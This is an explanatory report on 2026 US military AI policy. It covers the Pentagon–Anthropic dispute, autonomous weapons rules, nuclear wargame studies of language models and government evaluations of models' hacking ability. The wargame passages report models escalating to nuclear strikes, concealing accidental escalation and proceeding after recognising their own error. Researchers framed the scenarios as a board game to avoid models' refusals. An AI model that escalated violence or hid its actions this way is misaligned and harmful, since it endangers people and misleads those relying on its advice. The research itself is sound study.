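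The government's actions also showed how much it wanted Anthropic's technology. It gave itself months to replace Claude, and Hegseth had considered forcing the company to supply it. In April, White House officials were discussing possible collaboration on Mythos, another Anthropic model. Other agencies could stop using Claude much faster because their work with it was less critical or they had substitutes. One Food and Drug Administration contractor switched to a competing model.

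Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if all were fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its contract. Most of the threat to its revenue came from Hegseth's order to contractors. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures.

Government lawyers later described a much narrower policy. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told Lin's court the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department, or even as a general tool to write software for a national security system. By then some contractors had begun to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members feared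 similar treatment, without findings or a hearing. A supplier with that fear may accept "any lawful use" even when its engineers think a particular use is unsafe, and the department would then lose a warning it might have wanted.

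## Drones, autonomous weapons and a new military command

American policy allows the military to develop and use weapons that pick their own targets. This is one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit for Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have wrongly described such weapons as prohibited. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has any, but they have said it might be forced to develop them if its rivals do.

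### From remote control to autonomy

Most military drones still depend on people throughout a flight. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission needs three to six people for each small attack drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who approves the attack. The crew also needs an unbroken radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. Most drones that lose the link crash or drift off course.

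An autonomous weapon does the crew's work in software, roughly in this order:

1. Navigation: the software keeps the drone on its route, for example by matching camera images to a stored map when an enemy jams GPS.
2. Detection: a computer-vision model marks objects in view that might be targets.
3. Classification: the model gives each object a label, such as "tank" or "bus", and a score for how well it fits.
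4. Engagement: if the label is on the list of permitted targets and the score is high enough, the software steers the drone into the object or fires at it.

While the link works, a person can intervene at any step by moving the search area, correcting a label or calling off the attack. Without a link, people control the weapon only through the choices they made before launch: where and how long it may search, what it may attack, and how high the score must be.

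Navigation aids and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that reliably does everything by itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is not entirely consistent with the earlier claim. Small drones carry narrow models because their onboard computers are too weak to run a frontier model. Frontier models are more likely to appear in the software that coordinates many drones at once.

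Classification is the step where an error is most likely to kill the wrong people, and its accuracy depends on the surroundings as well as the software. Suppose a weapon's software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In an area with 500 of each, the weapon would target 475 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about 1% of its attacks would be wrong. Near a town with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, the same software would lead it to target 19 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so about a third of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

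### Approving, supervising and launching

Officials and critics often say there should be "a human in the loop", but they use the phrase for quite different degrees of control.

| What the person does | Usual name | Category in US policy | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects or approves each target | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | The weapon can attack only what the person already chose |
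| Watches and can stop an attack | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon stops or continues unsupervised, depending on its design |
| Sets the mission and launches | Out of the loop | Autonomous | The weapon continues within its preset limits |

The line between the first row and the others depends on how specifically a person chooses the targets. If an operator picks out a particular formation of tanks, a missile that homes in on them is semi-autonomous. If the operator orders an attack on any tank of a certain model in an area, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific group of targets.

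The power to stop an attack may also be of little use in practice. A drone that spots a vehicle 500 metres away and flies at 50 metres a second reaches it in 10 seconds. A person supervising 20 such drones, all attacking at about the same time, would have half a second for each. Automation bias would make that person even less likely to object.

*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official attributed a similar assurance to the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the directive gives no such assurance. It sets out how to approve weapons that need no further human input after activation. Perhaps the official meant that a person always authorises the mission, which is true in all three rows of the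 table.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment does not require manual control and can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who orders a swarm to destroy radars within a certain area for one hour might therefore comply with the directive without seeing any of the targets.

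This flexibility makes sense for a ship under missile attack, where nobody has time to approve each shot. It also makes the rule hard to enforce, because almost any human involvement could count as appropriate.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Reviewers check that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or requests instructions if it cannot. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

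Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles are also exempt if they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need."

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review, and smaller software changes still require testing. The 30-day target for new AI models would leave little time for review or testing if the department ever put those models into weapons.

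Congress also requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive and of waivers, and to report to them every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons approved and deployed. The public learns much less. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that an official would not say whether any weapon had been through the review since 2012.

### The overdue revision

The new version that NSPM-11 ordered was due by September 3, 2026, with a review every year after that. The government had still not published it near the end of September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency Xinhua that relays Washington Post reporting. No new text that could be compared with the 2023 version appears to have become public since. A revision may still exist, because the law requires the government to notify only the committees.

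The think tank CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that assigns targets to drones, as well as the drones themselves. Otherwise, a program could choose targets for a hundred simple drones while reviewers looked only at the drones. The definition refers to a "weapon system", so it arguably already covers such software, but an explicit rule would settle the matter. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also prefers updating the definitions to replacing them.

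The 90-day deadline worried Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, who wrote to Hegseth about American troops killed by their own side's weapons. He also warned that an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded autonomous weapon into causing an accident if that could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require by law a human role in decisions about force.

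In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the yearly defence policy bill that would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and end an attack, and the weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

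The supervision rule could conflict with the main military reason for autonomy, which is that weapons can keep fighting when the enemy has jammed the link to their operators. The rule changes little if it only requires a way to supervise a weapon while the link works. If it requires supervision at all times, it would prohibit the weapons in the last row of the table.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

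In August 2023 the Defense Department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the programme faced immense technical and personnel challenges in its early months. By the deadline, Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands.

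The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator late in 2025. It began with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 the department requested roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much, but Congress has not granted that money. In the same budget the department proposed cutting its operational testing office by two thirds, although the Senate committee's draft would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

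Hegseth reorganised the effort twice more in 2026. In July he created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component under it.

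Normally the services, such as the Army and Navy, buy equipment and train people, and combatant commands use them in operations. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it would do some of each job. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Hegseth's plan to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", which Hegseth presented as the lesson of Ukraine. A unit whose drones fail against a new jammer could then get a modified version without waiting for a separate purchasing office. The drawback is that the people who want a weapon quickly would also have more influence over the decision on whether it is ready.

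A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. West is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Vincent (2026) obtained West and Strasiser's memo of November 30 and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo calls for consultations with Congress on the command's powers by December 31, a nominee for its four-star commander by January 7, 2027, and initial operations by October 1, 2027.

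Creating a combatant command requires legislation. The Senate committee's draft would mandate a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the idea has some support in Congress. If no law passes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. That might produce a working headquarters by October, but it would have weaker control over budgets and equipment, and a later secretary could easily undo it.

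CSIS considers getting different drones to work together the harder problem, and more money and a new headquarters may not fix it. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones and connects them through a shared program called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. American services and manufacturers each have their own control software, and much of it is incompatible. CSIS had hoped the autonomous warfare group would build a common system. The new command would be better able to require one if it gets authority over what the services buy.

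### The cost exchange

The command's mission statement includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. Suppose an attack drone costs $35,000 and a missile that can shoot it down costs $4 million. These are round figures in the range of common estimates for an Iranian-designed Shahed drone and an American Patriot interceptor. The defender spends about 114 times as much as the attacker for each drone it destroys with one missile, and about 229 times as much if it fires two.

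Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. At about $35,000 each, the drones would have cost about $186 million, while firing one $4 million Patriot missile at each would have cost $21.2 billion. Partly because of this difference, Ukraine relies on guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors instead.

The price ratio exaggerates the attacker's advantage in one respect, because it leaves out the damage a missile prevents. Spending $4 million on a missile to save a $300 million radar is sensible. But the defender can run out of missiles. If it has 200 and each destroys one drone, the 201st drone gets through, and the attacker has spent only about $7 million by then. Factories that can build drones quickly are therefore worth more than a small stock of excellent drones.

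Cheap mass production can also help the defender. If an interceptor drone costs $5,000 and hits half the time, the defender needs an average of two to destroy one attacking drone. Those two cost $10,000, less than a third of the attacking drone's price.

Crew size is the next limit on drone use. Each small drone takes three to six people, so launching 1,000 at once would take 3,000 to 6,000. A military that wants to benefit fully from cheap drones therefore has a strong reason to let software fly them and, eventually, choose targets.

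### Whether force becomes easier to choose

Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, and therefore makes it easier to go to war. A related argument is that leaders hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers may die. Putting people at risk can also require large rescue operations, which drones avoid. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, by CSIS's count.

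Presidents ordered hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen while avoiding large ground operations there, which gives some support to the argument. But using uncrewed aircraft can also make it easier to hold back. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it harder to call off the strike if a pilot had died.

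Armies that rely on drones can still lose many soldiers, as both sides do in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. The claim that governments use force more readily when their own troops face less risk is most plausible for small strikes against enemies who cannot hit back, and much less plausible for a war with China. The 2026 Iran campaign is not a clear test of this claim, because the United States made heavy use of piloted aircraft when it started the campaign.

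### Deterrence and spread

Thousands of cheap drones could deter an invasion by making it clear that the invader would lose many ships and vehicles. The war in Ukraine shows that drones can inflict such losses, but it is a poor test of deterrence because both sides built up their drone fleets after the war had begun.

CSIS compares the advantage of building the coordinating software first to that of building the first nuclear weapon, which it says lasted a generation. The comparison is doubtful because nuclear weapons need rare materials and enormous facilities, while Delta was started by volunteers. CSIS itself also says that Ukraine and Russia are already ahead of the United States.

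Low prices help the United States buy drones, but they also help poorer states and armed groups do so. Russia's use of an Iranian design shows how quickly a cheap weapon can spread. The United States has more to lose from this than most countries because it keeps expensive ships and bases within reach of its rivals. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. The directive governs what American forces do, and foreign sales still go through the ordinary approval process. The risk that these weapons will spread is a better argument for an agreement among producers than for the United States giving them up alone.

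### Unlawful killings

The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated target selection can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Software does not fire out of fear or revenge, and a drone can wait for a better view because losing it matters little. Any recording it makes may also give investigators better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory.

However, the same classification error can recur in every copy of a weapon. Greater accuracy would not have saved the school in Minab. A soldier might notice children in a playground and refuse to fire, but software will hold fire only if its designers anticipated the situation and the sensors detect it. Prosecutors may also find it hard to prove that anyone intended an unlawful attack when a commander set the mission, an engineer set the threshold and the software selected the target.

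There is too little public evidence to say which effect would be larger. A fair comparison would need the rates of wrongful attacks by soldiers and by autonomous weapons in similar places, and militaries publish neither. The records of target selection proposed by the Senate committee would allow investigators with access to them to make the comparison. Until then, autonomous weapons are easiest to justify against clearly military objects in places with few civilians, such as ships at sea or incoming missiles, and much harder to justify against people in towns.

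### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban. The United States does not support one. In 2023 it instead issued a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024.

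In September 2026 negotiators in Geneva were finishing a text that could become the basis for a treaty. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards, 谭 writes, citing the Post's three sources and documents it had seen. The deleted passages would have required weapons to work in "predictable" and "reliable" ways, users to consider ethics, and people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The diplomats made the changes in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

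Only some of the deletions from the UN text depart from existing American policy. The 2023 directive requires weapons to function as anticipated. Removing "predictable" and "reliable" departs from that requirement, and would weaken American policy if the revised directive did the same. But the directive never required a person to review every target, so on that point the diplomats were defending existing policy. They may also have been willing to keep rules at home that they did not want in a treaty.

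Governments were due to meet again in Geneva in November to discuss whether to pursue a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block a treaty there. Supporters of a ban could negotiate one elsewhere without them, but it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

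## Experiments with AI advice in simulated international crises

The models that help the military choose targets could also advise leaders on whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons. No public record shows how such advice has changed a decision in a real nuclear crisis. These crises are rare, governments keep the records secret for decades, and nobody can rerun one without the AI to compare outcomes. Researchers therefore test models in wargames, simulated conflicts in which players choose each side's moves. They look mainly for escalation, a shift to more serious threats or greater violence.

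### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, with the same model playing all eight in any one simulation. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and starting point ten times and scored every action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack.

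All five models escalated, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. On this scale, one nuclear attack outweighs 30 peace initiatives, so rare events can dominate an average. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, escalated most. All five models are now obsolete, and the study matters mostly because later researchers used its method.

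Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves, 21 possible actions and no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest, the models differed systematically from the experts and from one another. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's decision. In the simulated discussions, the players barely responded to each other, and giving them different backgrounds did not change their choices as it should have, so a model is a poor substitute for a group of advisers who disagree.

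### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Of the 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in all, 18 were between different models and three were between copies of the same model. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

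The models chose from 30 actions. They saw a description of each action but not the value Payne had given it: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the action with the higher value usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap. A side that led by 5 points won outright.

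| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Reached 850 (threat against cities) | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the figure may be slightly too high, because a model that jumped straight to threatening cities would count without having fired anything. No model used any of the eight actions that involved conceding something. When a model reached 450 or higher, its opponent backed down on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

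GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most from game to game. In games without a deadline, it rarely reached 450 and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six out of eight.

### One game, turn by turn

The game in which Claude played itself lasted only seven turns. State A was a rising power with weaker conventional forces and a larger nuclear arsenal. State B was a declining power that wanted to keep its position. Payne quotes the players in five of the turns but does not always identify which side he is quoting.

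- **Turn 1.** State A called this "my decisive moment as the rising power" and argued for bold action. State B made what it considered a moderate opening move, to keep its opponent guessing.
- **Turn 2.** State A wanted to maintain its momentum while "carefully managing the escalation ladder".
- **Turn 4.** The crisis became nuclear.
- **Turn 5.** State A was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It reasoned that it could not win with conventional forces and turned to nuclear signals. One of the players recognised "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) because backing down would teach rivals that pressure worked.
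- **Turn 6.** A player admitted that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation". It threatened the other side's cities (850) anyway.
- **Turn 7.** State A chose the threat against cities, saying that this would put the most pressure on State B while "staying below actual nuclear use". State B did not want to appear weak, but ended the turn at a lesser nuclear threat (350). State A reached 5 points and won.

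The gap on the last turn was 850 − 350 = 500, which gave State A a large gain. Under Payne's rules, a threat against cities counts as only 350 until one side has used nuclear weapons. Without the strikes on turn 5, both sides would have scored 350 on the last turn and the threat would have gained State A nothing. The players explained their choices in terms of resolve and reputation, but State A won because the rules made its threat worth more after a nuclear strike.

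The explanations are also weak evidence of why a model acted. Payne had each model write its assessment before choosing an action, so the text was not written afterwards to justify the choice. But the player that identified its own error on turn 6 went ahead anyway.

### How much depends on the set-up

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to Payne's rule for accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Accidents never made an action milder. Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which an accident escalated to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The critique is right that press coverage gave a misleading picture,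 and Payne's own paper reports where the accidents happened. But before the accidents, GPT-5.2 had still chosen multiple tactical nuclear strikes in one game and a final warning before an attack on cities in the other.

The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines had different stories. In one, the players read that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike. A model that escalates after reading this may be responding to the deadline or doing what the prompt suggests. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two.

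Two other 2026 studies used GPT-5.2, so it is a useful test of how far such results carry over. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models to advise a nuclear-armed nation in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and told the models that their leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs in every version. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what real countries should do in scenarios written by experts. In the crisis scenarios, all eight, including GPT-5.2, recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2's behavior in any one of the three studies is a poor guide to its behavior in the other two.

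Seemingly trivial changes, such as the language used, can also matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched nuclear weapons in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave a rate of 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the large differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims, which is plausible but unproven. Several other models launched almost every time in every language.

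Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as encouraging. They reran the peaceful scenario from Rivera's study ten times per setting with one small model. Asking each nation to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making the model's output less random cut it by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

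Their result shows that a careful user can make a model less aggressive, but a careless or belligerent user could presumably make it more aggressive just as easily. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice, because the scoring does not measure whether a nation achieved its aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 avoided escalation and lost.

#### Fixed menus and known games

All of these studies made models choose from a list, which may have left out what they would otherwise have recommended. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises, and more often on other subjects, such as arms control. When they did, they usually proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of the 40 proposals to the answer the same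 model normally gave. Fixed lists therefore seem to leave out conditions and compromises more than they change the overall direction of the advice.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a game. Touchent used a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model that launches nuclear weapons in a game might therefore refuse to recommend a launch in a real crisis. This is only partly reassuring, because military planners regularly run exercises and could easily describe a real question as an exercise. Rivera's team told their models that the actions had real consequences, and the models still escalated, although they may have recognised the simulation because the nations were named after colours.

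### When a person makes the decision

Models made the decisions in the games run by Rivera's team and by Payne. Touchent and Jensen's team asked models for recommendations, but no leader received them. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. These experiments cannot show what a leader does after reading a model's advice, which is the practical question.

The experiments show that the advice may be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A leader who asked once would not see this inconsistency. Staff could discover it by asking several times, but they would then have to decide which answer to pass on.

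Models also gave different advice to different countries, recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Most of these recommendations were threats, and Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make them seem normal. But an adviser that almost never recommends nuclear use might also restrain a leader who is more inclined to strike.

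The best evidence on how military people treat AI advice comes from a much simpler task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point the aircraft identification test that Horowitz and Kahn had used with the public. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested.

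That is mildly encouraging because the cadets paid attention to whether the adviser deserved trust. However, they had been much more accurate in practice rounds (77% against 52%), so they had less reason to change their answers. Identifying an aircraft also has a correct answer, while there may be no way to check a prediction of how a rival will react to a threat.

Rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

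In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put people in a similar position with an AI system to advise them, and reports evidence of automation bias. The natural next step would be to have experienced officials play the same crisis with and without an AI adviser. Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models among the research still to be done.

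### Human control of nuclear weapons

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy to keep people in charge of that decision. The policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, so its description of the policy as "historic" is not impartial. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of commitment to human control.

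These commitments cover the final decision but do much less to control what informs it. A president who approved a strike two minutes after reading a model's recommendation would still have made the decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising a human role in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. But the review is policy, and a later administration can replace it without Congress.

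The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The phrase is nearly the same as the one in the directive on autonomous weapons, and just as open to interpretation. A separate U.S. Senate bill (2026) would cover more than the launch decision, because it classes any use of AI related to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence". That could include a model that only summarises warnings or drafts options.

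The government has published little about the AI it uses in this area. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help his staff analyse information faster but must never make the decision. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the Defense Department tested five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023. The department's pace-setting projects now include agents for battle planning, but no public information connects them with nuclear plans.

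### Early warning and time to decide

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, radars follow the missiles, and officers assess the warning before the president hears the options. Suppose that detection and assessment take 10 minutes, and sending and carrying out an order takes 8. With a 30-minute flight, a president who wants to launch before the missiles land would have 12 minutes to decide. Software that cut detection and assessment to 4 minutes would give the president 18.

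The president would have the extra time only if nobody else used it up. Commanders might expect an answer sooner because the analysis was ready sooner. A rival might conclude that the United States could attack or respond faster and put its own forces on higher alert, as in the arms race argument. A confident recommendation could also end a discussion that would have exposed a mistake. Elbaum and Panter, who favour using the models, accept that leaders sometimes need to slow down in a crisis.

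Speed matters less if the president can wait. American missile submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so the United States could retaliate after the first missiles had landed. Relying on them could give a president more time to decide than any software would.

Faster warning also helps little if the warning is false. Suppose a system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, about 91% are real. The right response to the same alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

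A language model could affect that earlier judgement. If it had spent the previous week describing a rival's exercises as preparations for war, officers would be more likely to believe a false alarm, even if the warning system contained no AI. In Payne's games, models regularly mistook an opponent's accidental escalation for a deliberate act, and no model told its opponent that its own escalation had been accidental. Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because it showed only a few missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve far more. An AI adviser would help most in such a case if it had information from a source other than the faulty sensor.

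## Government access to models that find software flaws

AI companies can use their own models before anyone else. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked them to give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. A few weeks matter more here than in most government work, because the first person to learn of a serious software flaw can have it repaired or use it to break in.

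Most large programs contain flaws that let an outsider do something the programmers never intended, such as read other customers' records. A model looks for these flaws the same way for defenders and attackers. It reads the code, guesses where the code might fail and tests the guess. A defender then reports the flaw to the software's maker, which writes a correction, called a patch, that every user has to install. An attacker keeps the flaw secret and uses it to break into unpatched systems.

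If defenders get a new model first, they can repair many of the flaws that an attacker's copy would later find. If both get it at the same time, attackers probably gain at first, since they need only one unrepaired machine while defenders have to fix every machine. Defenders may do better in the long run, because a repaired flaw is gone and a company can check new code before selling it.

### What the models could do in April and in December

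Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had it attack a simulated company network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete the attack, which the institute estimated would take people about 20 hours. But the network was small and weakly defended, and Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos later did, also in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

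By December the institute had a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours in the headline was its best run.

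The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside, and it does not show whether the models could avoid detection.

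Breaking into a network also differs from finding unknown flaws in software that millions of people use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to measuring the latter, because its main test uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, but much ordinary software is presumably easier than those targets.

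Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to think that harm may not quickly follow from capability. It is a weaker reason to doubt the capability itself, and the December results leave little doubt that the capability is real.

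### The order of June 2

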